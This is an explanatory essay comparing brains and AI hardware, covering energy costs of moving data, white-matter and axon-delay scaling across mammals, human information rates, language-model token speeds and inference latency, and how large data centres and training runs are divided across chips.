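Cannell calculates the energy needed to move data in a brain-sized neural network running on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The network's connection strengths fill about 10¹⁵ bits. If each bit travels 3 centimetres from memory at 100 fJ per millimetre, one step of the network uses 3,000 joules, and 100 steps a second use 300 kilowatts. The brain doesn't have to move these bits, because it stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of them than connection strengths.

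GPUs make up part of the difference by fetching each value once and using it for many copies of the network. With 1,000 copies, the power used for fetching falls to 300 watts per copy. Cannell estimates a total of about a kilowatt per copy, 100 times what he allows for the brain. The criticism of the tile model doesn't affect this argument, which relies only on the wire losses in today's chips. Engineers could save a great deal of energy by putting memory next to the circuits that use it, whether or not those losses have a physical minimum.

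Neuroscience News reports that current AI chips operate at about a billion times the Landauer limit. Forethought's starting point is more efficient, at 10¹³ FLOPs per joule, which means each FLOP uses about 35 million times the limit for one bit. Such figures vary with the chip and the precision of the arithmetic. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOPs from each joule, five times as many as Forethought's chip. If it does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the chip is already 20 times as efficient as the brain.

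### How far machines could outrun the brain

Even if Cannell were right about conventional hardware, his limit would apply only to the work a machine does per joule, and a machine can use far more joules than a brain. One commenter drew an analogy with birds, which use calories efficiently but take much longer to get from New York to London than a plane burning cheap jet fuel.

Byrnes also argued that if an AI with human-level performance used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage where he lives. He expects the supply of chips to run out long before the supply of electricity. Cannell largely agreed, except for robots, which have to carry their own power. He also calculated that all the power the world produces, about 5 terawatts by his figure, would run only 250 million such AIs at 20 kilowatts each. At the brain's efficiency, the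 same power would run hundreds of billions.

Energy efficiency therefore affects how many minds a civilisation can run more than how large one of them can be. A machine with a million times the brain's computing power and the same efficiency would need 20 megawatts, slightly more than the Tianhe-2 supercomputer drew in 2013.

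## What animal brains of different sizes show

Mammal brains weigh from less than a gram in the smallest shrew to more than 8,000 grams in the largest whale. In *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex*, Finlay (2016) likens this range to the problem of scaling up a computing device, because the cortex keeps its basic layers and connections at every size. Comparing species can help show how much wiring and delay increase with brain size, and whether ability increases too.

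### White matter grows faster than grey

The cortex's grey matter contains the cell bodies of its neurons and their local connections. The white matter beneath it contains the long axons that link distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared the two volumes in 59 species, including mice, monkeys, an elephant and four cetaceans (the group that contains whales and dolphins). They found that the volume of white matter, *W*, grows with the volume of grey matter, *G*, roughly as

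*W* ∝ *G*^1.23.

An animal with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. A mouse has 112 cubic millimetres of grey matter and 13 of white, a ratio of about nine to one. A sea lion has 113,200 cubic millimetres of grey matter and 56,100 of white, a ratio of about two to one.

Zhang and Sejnowski explain this with geometry. They assume that every square millimetre of cortex sends out long axons with the same total cross-section. The volume of white matter is then proportional to the cortex's area multiplied by the average length of its long axons. If the cortex always had the same thickness, its area would be proportional to *G*. Tightly packed axons have an average length proportional to the cube root of *G*, so *W* would grow as *G* × *G*^(1/3), or *G*^(4/3). But the cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, so its area grows more slowly than its volume. A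 thickness that grew as *G*^0.1 would lower the exponent from 1.33 to 1.23.

Wiring outgrows processors in Sandberg's imaginary diamond computer, Zeus, for much the same reason.

Later studies found that the rule is less universal than its name suggests. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) compared five rodents with nine primates and a tree shrew, measuring volumes and counting neurons. White matter grew with grey matter at similar rates in the two groups, but its growth with the number of neurons differed greatly between them.

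| | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of white matter volume against grey matter volume | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| Exponent of white matter volume against number of cortical neurons | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| White matter needed for 1,000 times as many neurons, if the trend continued | about 1 million times as much | about 1,700 times as much |

The last row extrapolates the trends well beyond the animals in the study, but it shows how much the drawbacks of a larger brain depend on its design. Rodents with more cortical neurons also have larger neurons, spaced further apart, whereas the size of primate neurons hardly changes. One hemisphere of a bonnet macaque's cortex has 830 million neurons, compared with 153 million in a capybara's, although the macaque's contains less grey matter.

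Shared ancestry can distort these comparisons because closely related species are not independent evidence. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* (2010) corrected for this in monkeys, apes and humans and also found an exponent of 1.18 for white matter against grey. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) concluded that no single rule relates white matter to grey in all the mammal groups it examined. White matter still outgrows grey in both rodents and primates. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch and colleagues, 2021) found the same trend in brain scans of 14 primate species whose cerebral volumes varied more than 350-fold. The disagreement is therefore about how steep the increase is and what causes it.

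### Thicker axons and longer delays

Axons in a larger brain have to carry signals farther. Thicker axons can make up for the distance because they carry signals faster, but they take up a lot of room.

Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height. Its long axons become twice as long, so they must carry signals twice as fast to keep the crossing time the same, and that requires twice the diameter. Each axon then takes up eight times the volume. The brain's volume has also grown eightfold, so it can keep its old delay only if it has no more long axons than before. If it uses the new space for extra connections instead, at least some signals must take longer to arrive.

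Thick axons also need more energy than thin ones, even when they carry no signals, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025). Axons do not seem to thicken in proportion to the brain, and *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (2014) infers that long-distance delays must increase as brains get larger.

Real brains seem to compromise by speeding up only some connections. Cipollini and Cottrell (2013), in *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling*, note that the thickest 0.1% of axons between the hemispheres vary in thickness with brain size, but the average axon does not speed up enough to make up for the extra distance. A few urgent signals can therefore stay fairly fast in a large brain, while many others travel along thinner, slower fibres.

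Primate data show how much delay remains. The corpus callosum is the main bundle of axons between the brain's left and right hemispheres. Phillips and colleagues measured the diameters of its axons in 15 primates from 14 species and calculated how long signals would take to cross. Bennett reanalysed their data in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026).

| | Axons of median diameter | Fast axons (95th percentile of diameter) |
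|---|---|---|
| Increase in crossing time across the sample | 3.36-fold | 3.12-fold |
| Exponent of crossing time against brain mass | 0.224 | 0.197 |
| 95% interval for the exponent (median axons) or equivalent (fast axons) | 0.168 to 0.283 | 0.116 to 0.289 |

Brain mass varied 148-fold across the same animals. The width of a brain grows roughly with the cube root of its mass, so if signals had travelled at one speed in all of them, the crossing time would have grown about 5.3-fold. Instead, a signal took about 11 milliseconds to cross through a median axon in the fastest case and 38 in the slowest, and between 3 and 9 milliseconds through a fast axon. Thicker axons therefore made up for some of the extra distance, but larger brains still had longer delays.

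Bennett, who uses these delays in a theory of how large a conscious mind can be, calls the fits a rough guide. They cover few animals and do not correct for shared ancestry. The crossing times are also inferred from axon anatomy rather than measured in living animals.

Human brains seem to have gained little signal speed to match their extra size. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009) reports that axons in the corpus callosum are slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. Signals therefore take longer to travel between the hemispheres in our larger brains.

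Nerves outside the brain have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the thickest axons in an elephant's sciatic nerve, which runs down the leg, are only about twice as thick as a shrew's. The elephant's carry signals at about 70 metres per second and the shrew's at 42, but the elephant's leg is many times longer.

### Does delay divide the brain into specialists?

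A large brain could also reduce delays by sending fewer signals over long distances. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo, Doty and colleagues suggested that this is why the two hemispheres of the human brain specialise in different tasks, as they do for language.

Ringo and colleagues estimated that an average myelinated axon between the left and right temporal lobes takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. One such delay is probably acceptable, but if a task's signals have to go back and forth twice, the crossings alone take over 100 milliseconds. Thicker fibres are faster, but there are too few of them to carry much detail. The researchers therefore expected the processing for each detailed, urgent task to be concentrated in one hemisphere, and predicted that elephants and cetaceans would also have highly specialised hemispheres.

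They supported the idea with a simulated neural network that had two halves. The network learned to match one string of binary digits with another, and signals took either 1 or 10 time steps to cross between its halves. After training, the researchers cut the links between the halves. When the network had little time to answer, the version with short delays lost more accuracy, which suggested that its halves had relied on each other more.

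Cipollini and Cottrell found a simpler explanation for the result. A signal arrives nine time steps later in the slow network than in the fast one. When they shifted one set of results by nine steps, the two curves overlapped. The delay had postponed cooperation between the halves without otherwise weakening it. The original network also had a flaw. Both halves fed the same output units, so they could still affect each other's answers through a short path.

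Cipollini and Cottrell also point out that matching areas in the two hemispheres are often active together, even where the axons between them are thin and slow, and that some animals with small brains have specialised hemispheres. They think hemispheres specialise because the timing of signals between them is unreliable in infancy. Newborns have many very thin callosal axons, whose delays vary, and the human brain grows unusually fast after birth. Their simulations used a small network that learned binary strings, and adding noise to the links between its halves made each half depend less on the other. This suggests that their explanation is possible, though such a network is very different from a child's brain.

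The prediction about larger brains has had only partial support. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, collected studies of hand or paw preference in 28 species. If delay makes hemispheres specialise, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals with no preference. The study found no significant relationship between brain mass and the number of such individuals. Larger-brained species did have more right-handed individuals and fewer left-handed ones, but the delay hypothesis gives no reason to favour one side. The sample contained no elephants or cetaceans, and paw preference is only one kind of specialisation, so the test leaves part of the prediction open.

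Larger brains also seem to have sparser connections. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) calculates the probability that any two cortical neurons connect by dividing the average number of synapses per neuron by the number of neurons. If a cubic millimetre of cortex has about the same number of synapses in all species, as the paper assumes, a cortex with ten times the volume has a connection probability 45% lower in rodents and 83% lower in primates. The fall is steeper in primates because they fit more neurons into the added space.

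The calculation doesn't show why the number of connections per neuron fails to rise in proportion to the number of neurons. Saving space, saving energy and avoiding delay could each explain it.

### Neuron counts and ability

Humans have neither the largest brains nor the most neurons. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives these approximate counts, where the cortex means the neocortex.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
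|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 billion | 20 billion |
| Elephant | 250 billion | 6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | unknown | 37 billion |

Davis objected to Bostrom that the elephant's brain is larger than ours but does not bring greater ability. This might be because the elephant's cortex has less than a third as many neurons as ours. However, the pilot whale's cortex appears to have nearly twice as many neurons as a human's, which makes this explanation less convincing.

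Researchers disagree about how many cortical neurons to expect in whales. In a paper on rodents, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues wrote that large cetaceans probably have far fewer than primates, because their neurons are so widely spaced. If the higher count for pilot whales is right, either the number of cortical neurons is a poor measure of ability or pilot whales have abilities that people have not learned to test, partly because an animal without hands cannot show its intelligence by making tools.

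### Is the human brain near a maximum?

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. In anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans), he finds that grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume, while white matter grows faster. If a growing brain keeps its parts equally connected, it needs more and more wiring, and its signals take longer to arrive. Eventually the delays cancel the benefit of adding neurons. A brain can postpone this by dividing its work among specialised areas, but each area has less access to information from the others.

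The argument gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it is harder to show that humans are close to the point where the returns stop. The largest whale brains weigh about six times as much as ours, so biology permits larger brains, although weight is a poor measure of how much useful computing a brain does. According to Hofman, grey matter makes up about the same percentage of the brain in all anthropoid primates, so white matter has not yet begun to crowd it out in humans.

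Hofman's limit also assumes a brain built from neurons. A machine with faster signals would reach diminishing returns at a different size, depending on how fast its processors run and how often they need to communicate.

### Limits that machines would share

Having a body limits brain size in several ways. A newborn's head must fit through the birth canal, and Cipollini and Cottrell suggest that newborns' thin axons may help keep it small enough. A larger brain also needs either more food or lower energy use elsewhere in the body, because brain tissue uses about ten times as much power as the same quantity of other tissue, by Cannell's figures. Neither limit applies to a data centre, which its owners can assemble at full size.

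Brains also have to grow from a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, too few to specify some 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, so neurons must form connections by general rules. Finlay describes one such pattern in mice and macaques, in which the probability of a connection falls exponentially with distance. Evolution can modify rules like these only through small changes that leave each generation able to survive, whereas an engineer could discard the old layout and design a new one for a larger machine.

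The trade-off between signal speed and thickness is also mostly biological. Light travels as fast through a thin optical fibre as through a thick one, so keeping the delay the same does not require a cable eight times as bulky, as it would in a brain. Very thin electrical wires are an exception, because their resistance slows signals.

The geometry behind Zhang and Sejnowski's exponent also applies to machines. Thinner cables let a machine grow larger before wiring takes up most of its volume, but wiring's share changes differently with size only if the machine has fewer long links or its links lengthen more slowly than the machine grows.

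Delays also depend on where the wiring runs. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (2005), Wen and Chklovskii calculate that a highly connected network has shorter delays if it keeps its local circuits apart from its long cables. Long cables running through the local circuits would push neighbouring neurons further apart and lengthen the connections between them. With about 10,000 connections per neuron and wires a thousandth of a millimetre thick, the theory predicts a cortex about a millimetre deep, which is roughly the depth of real ones. By the same calculation, a machine would have shorter delays if its processors sat in dense clusters with the long cables routed around them.

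The volume of wiring and the signal delay are therefore both reasons to build a large machine from modules that do most of their work locally, each small enough for its parts to stay synchronized.

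## Measurements of how fast brains and AI models think

Timing whole systems, such as people doing tasks and AI models writing text, gives much smaller speed ratios than comparing processors with neurons. A 2-gigahertz processor runs ten million times as fast as a neuron that fires 200 times a second, but nobody has built an AI that thinks ten million times faster than a person.

### Ten bits per second

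*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of about a thousand. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second.

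To calculate the information rate of human behavior, Zheng and Meister count the different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, so finger speed is not the only limit.

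In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking, so perception can be timed separately from movement. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes works out at 5 bits per second.

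Zheng and Meister also give higher figures of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Ten bits per second is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. The result also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second when counted by sounds but only about 13 when counted by words.

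Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, while a person's entire behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, roughly what a single cortical neuron can transmit. They attribute much of the gap to a switch from parallel to serial processing. The eye and the visual cortex analyse all parts of an image at once, but people who face two tasks at once have to delay one of them, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Why deliberate thought is serial is still unexplained.

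### Objections to the estimate

Even feats of photographic memory can involve a low rate of information intake. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he took in about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or 4 bits per second. One scientific report, from 1970, implies a rate of around 100 bits per second, but it concerned a single person, and Zheng and Meister know of no later study that supports it.

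Another objection is that people learn a lot unconsciously. Zheng and Meister answer by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes. This rewired their visual cortex, but learning that lines lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only about 2 bits.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a reply by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement. They say this control uses most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information people process. Their point matters more for comparing people with robots than for comparing how fast people and machines reason.

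*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that the estimates also come from people using their own bodies and a fixed interface, such as a keyboard. They can't rule out a higher rate through another channel, although the speedcubing result suggests that movement is not the main bottleneck.

A bigger problem with using this measure for the speed of thought is that it counts the information in an answer, not the work of finding it. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 possible moves produces 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. That player may be thinking as hard and as fast as a typist who produces a thousand times as many bits per second.

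### Why a language model takes time over each word

Language models write in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model normally has to finish one before it can start the next. To produce a token, the model passes data through all its layers in order, because each layer works on the output of the previous one.

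In *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), Ege Erdil, who proposed the cable test in the debate over Cannell's wires, models how long this takes. Erdil counts four large multiplications that must happen one after another in a typical layer. Two are in the attention step, which draws on earlier parts of the text, and two are in the processing step after it. A model with 80 layers therefore performs 320 multiplications in a row for every token.

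The arithmetic itself takes very little of the time. On a single chip, the time per token is the larger of two quantities,

*pN*/*B* and 2*Nb*/*C*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the values set in training), *p* the bytes each one takes up, *B* the memory bandwidth, *b* the number of requests the chip handles together and *C* its computing speed in FLOP/s. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which fill 70 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100, a widely used GPU, can read 3.3 terabytes per second from its main memory, so it needs 21 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic for one request takes only 0.07 milliseconds.

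The chip can therefore serve about 300 users in nearly the same time as one, because it fetches each parameter only once for all their requests. Total throughput rises about 300-fold, but each user still gets at most 47 tokens per second.

To raise serial speed, a company can split the parameters among several GPUs, so that each has less to read. But the GPUs must then combine their partial results after every multiplication. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the time per token becomes

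*t* = 2*Lrh*(√*n* − 1) + *pN*/(*nB*),

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer, *h* the time a message takes to get from one GPU to the next and *n* the number of GPUs. Adding GPUs shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges. With two bytes per parameter and one microsecond per message, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 GPUs. Each token then takes 1.6 milliseconds of reading and 2.6 of communication, for a maximum of 234 tokens per second. On 100 GPUs the speed would drop to about 160.

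A 2-gigahertz processor completes about 8.5 million cycles in the time this system takes to produce one token, so clock rate is a poor measure of how fast a model thinks. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, much farther than the distance between neighbouring GPUs, so for now most of the delay comes from the equipment and software that pass messages on, rather than from the speed of light. Engineers can still reduce that delay.

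Erdil's full model also includes the time needed to start each operation. In this model, Llama 3 70B, at one byte per parameter, reaches at most 105 tokens per second on V100s and 152 on H100s, which means two generations of newer chips raised the maximum serial speed by about 45%.

Larger models also run more slowly. As a rule of thumb, the maximum speed of a model that uses all its parameters for every token is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. A model a hundred times as large would run at a tenth of the speed on similar hardware. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, close to what the rule predicts. Speed also rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, according to *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work by the research group Epoch AI. Doubling the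 speed would therefore take eight times the bandwidth. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster than their total size suggests.

Speculative decoding partly avoids the serial bottleneck. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected one, without changing its output probabilities. If it accepts each guess 80% of the time, a batch of five yields 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil finds that the method can roughly double a large model's speed at the same cost.

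### How fast leading models write

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 62 tokens per second for a model that Anthropic released that month. Some companies also offer faster modes. Claude Opus 5 normally writes 53 tokens per second and its fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

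Specialised chips have brought a larger gain. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, its most intelligent model at the time, at up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed. It uses Cerebras chips, each about the size of a dinner plate. A chip this large can keep more of its communication on one piece of silicon, and its memory sits beside its arithmetic circuits, so it reduces both kinds of delay in Erdil's formula. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, exceeded 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips.

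The table compares these speeds with human ones. The typing and speaking rates are from Zheng and Meister, converted to tokens at three-quarters of a word per token, and the reading speed is from Epoch AI.

| | Tokens per second | Relative to speech |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typist, 120 words a minute | 2.7 | 0.75 times |
| Clear narration, 160 words a minute | 3.6 | 1 |
| Human reading | about 10 | 3 times |
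| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 15 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 17 times |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 210 times |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 280 times |

These comparisons overstate human speed in some respects. The typist is copying a text, and people write more slowly when they compose their own. Ten tokens per second is 450 words a minute, which is fast for a reader.

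Converting tokens to bits gives a similar ratio. If a model's text is as unpredictable as ordinary English, a model writing 54 tokens per second produces about 200 bits per second, and one writing 750 produces about 2,800. Zheng and Meister imagined a future in which machines that think at thousands of bits per second replace human drivers. By this measure, the fastest models already write at that rate.

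Another way to measure speed is to count the steps done in series each second. A model with 80 layers that writes 54 tokens per second works through about 4,300 layers a second, while Bostrom estimates that the brain performs little more than a hundred sequential steps in that time. By this count the model is about 40 times as fast, though a layer and a neural step are very different, and the leading companies seldom publish how many layers their models have.

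All of these ratios are far below the 10,000-fold advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares derived from transistor speeds in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. That estimate was for circuits designed to imitate a brain, which today's models don't run on, so the ratios don't refute it.

### Why a token is not a thought

A model's writing speed is a poor guide to how soon it finishes a task. GPT-6 Astra writes 54 tokens per second, and the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 53. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Astra also scores higher on the test, with 72.6% against Sol's 65.7%.

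A highly capable model can still be slow. Claude Fable 5.2 came top of Artificial Analysis's intelligence index in November 2026 but took an average of 45 minutes per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). It took more than four minutes to produce its first token, and it wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model over the whole index.

Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode with Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that Sol writes 11 times as fast as Fable 5. But the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026) that Sol finished the exam only seven times as fast, in 11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes, with similar accuracy.

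A standard model makes one pass through its layers for every token, whether the token is a comma or the key step in a proof. A person can have an idea without putting it into words, and may see in a moment something that a model works out over several pages. To find out which thinks faster, one would have to give both the same task and time each one until it reached an answer of the same quality, and the result would depend heavily on the task.

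### Faster clocks need more power

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell thinks energy limits brains to a thousand steps a second or fewer. If each operation already uses close to the minimum energy, a circuit that performs a thousand times as many operations per second needs a thousand times the power. He points out that low voltage does not explain the slow speed, because an electronic circuit could switch millions of times a second even at the tiny voltages neurons use.

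On his figures, a brain-like circuit that uses 10 watts at 1 kilohertz (a thousand cycles a second) would use about 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz. At 1 gigahertz, a machine the size of a brain would have to shed about a billion watts per square metre. If radiation were its only way to lose this heat, its surface would reach about 11,500 kelvin, roughly twice as hot as the Sun's surface.

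A building can supply a machine with ten megawatts, since Tianhe-2 used more. It is harder to spread the machine out enough to stay cool while keeping it small enough for its signals to keep up. The table gives rough estimates for a cube with the brain's energy efficiency, assuming that coolant can remove 100 watts from every cubic centimetre, which is optimistic, and that signals travel at half the speed of light.

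| Speed relative to a brain | Power | Least width for cooling | Greatest width at a delay ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 kilowatts | 5 centimetres | 150 metres |
| 100,000 times | 1 megawatt | 22 centimetres | 1.5 metres |
| 1 million times | 10 megawatts | 46 centimetres | 15 centimetres |

Up to about 400,000 times the brain's speed, a machine could in principle be large enough to cool and still small enough for signals to keep its parts as closely in step as a brain's. A machine 100,000 times as fast as a brain would be about a metre wide and would need 100 megawatts, even if each operation used 100 times as much energy as in a brain. Cannell's argument explains why evolution kept animal brains slow, but it does not rule out a machine many thousands of times faster if its owners can pay for the power.

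Cannell also claims that a large, slow memory is fundamentally more powerful than a small, fast one. A machine with a fixed power supply can move only so many bits per second, so it can either read a huge memory slowly, as the brain does, or read a tiny memory very often. Cannell prefers the large memory because a machine that learns has to store what it has observed. The brain's synapses can hold about as many bits as the senses deliver in a lifetime, after compression, and he doubts this is a coincidence.

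Zheng and Meister's figures cast doubt on that explanation. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses can store about 50 terabytes, but a person who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. By that estimate, the brain has about 10,000 times the capacity its memories need. The spare capacity might still be useful, for instance by letting the brain learn through simple but wasteful methods.

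The way companies run AI models supports Cannell's claim better. A small model can write several times as fast as a large one on the same chips, yet customers still pay for large models that write about 50 to 60 tokens per second. But the trade-off he describes between size and speed is strict only when power and hardware are fixed. Ultrafast mode runs the same large model up to 14 times faster on different chips. A data centre can buy both a large memory and high speed, at least until its chips lose more time exchanging results than they save by dividing the work.

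### Subjective distance

The faster a mind runs, the longer it has to wait, by its own reckoning, for signals from far away. If it thinks *k* times as fast as a person, light that crosses a distance *d* seems to take

*kd*/*c*

seconds, where *c* is the speed of light. Light's 0.04-second crossing of the Earth is too short for a person to notice. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, it would seem to take about 12 hours, and a question and its answer nearly a full day. For a person, a signal delay of 12 hours would mean that the other party was almost three times as far away as Neptune.

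The last two columns of the table apply the same multiplication to delays that have nothing to do with distance.

| Speed relative to a person | Light crosses a 100-metre building | Light crosses the Earth | A person takes a minute to reply | An experiment takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 5 microseconds | 0.6 seconds | 15 minutes | 15 hours |
| 200 times | 67 microseconds | 8.5 seconds | 3.3 hours | 8 days |
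| 10,000 times | 3.3 milliseconds | 7 minutes | 7 days | 1.1 years |
| 1 million times | 0.33 seconds | 12 hours | 1.9 years | 114 years |

Current models write roughly 15 to 200 times as fast as people speak. At those multiples of human speed, the parts of a planet-wide system could still hold something like a conversation with each other. At a million times human speed, only parts within the same building could, so a faster system would again have to be smaller.

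In most practical work, waiting for people and experiments would limit speed long before the speed of light did. Faster models can shorten some of this waiting, because part of it is time spent thinking. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast mode to let them fit several rounds into one working day.

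The mode sped up whole tasks less than it sped up writing. 机器之心 reports that it finished tasks 5.6 times as fast on GDPval, a test made up of economically valuable office work. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went on things that did not speed up. If those things still took as long, a model that wrote infinitely fast would finish the same tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard version.

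## Computers spread over buildings and continents

AI companies now run computers that fill groups of buildings, and some of these computers link sites more than a thousand kilometres apart. How severely signal delay limits such a machine depends on whether it is training a model or running a finished one.

### The largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came second with about 946 megawatts. At 20 watts per brain, the two sites could power 52 million and 47 million brains. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so their order is uncertain. In the same month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed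 Colossus 2 as the world's largest in a comparison of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

These sites match fewer brains in computing capacity than in electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, at its full planned size, would have 1,531 megawatts of power and as much computing capacity as 1.8 million H100 chips. It would use as much power as 77 million brains. An H100 can perform at most 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so the site could reach 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is the computing capacity of 3.6 million brains.

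A "data centre" in these rankings may be several buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and Epoch AI can count them as one even if no network connects them. One site can also run many unrelated jobs at once. The rankings therefore measure the size of a facility, which may be much larger than any single system running in it.

### Four ways to split a training run

A model learns through a long series of updates. In each one, the model passes a batch of text forward through its layers. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors, and the training program makes those changes. The largest training runs need far too much arithmetic for one chip. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide the work.

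| Split | What each group of chips does | What it must send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data (data parallelism) | Runs a whole copy of the model on part of the batch | A proposed change to every parameter | Once per update |
| Within layers (tensor parallelism) | Handles a slice of each layer | Partial results for every token | After every one or two multiplications |
| Between layers (pipeline parallelism) | Handles a few of the layers | Each token's intermediate results | Whenever a token moves on to the next group |
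| Between experts (expert parallelism) | Handles some of a layer's "experts", alternative sets of parameters of which each token uses only a few | Each token's intermediate results | At every layer |

Large runs combine several of these. Training Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, involved a 64-way split by data, an 8-way split between layers and an 8-way split within layers, which required 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

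Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper gives formulas for how many numbers each split sends over the network. With the paper's figures for Falcon-180B and 80 layers, the split by data sends about 23 trillion numbers per update and the split between layers about 0.7 trillion. The split within layers sends about 115 trillion, even though it divides the work only eight ways, so companies keep this split among neighbouring chips with very fast links.

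Splitting between layers needs little bandwidth but can leave chips idle. If the whole batch went through eight groups of chips in one piece, only one group would be working at any moment. Engineers cut the batch into *m* smaller pieces that follow one another through the groups. With *p* groups, the idle share of the time is

(*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*).

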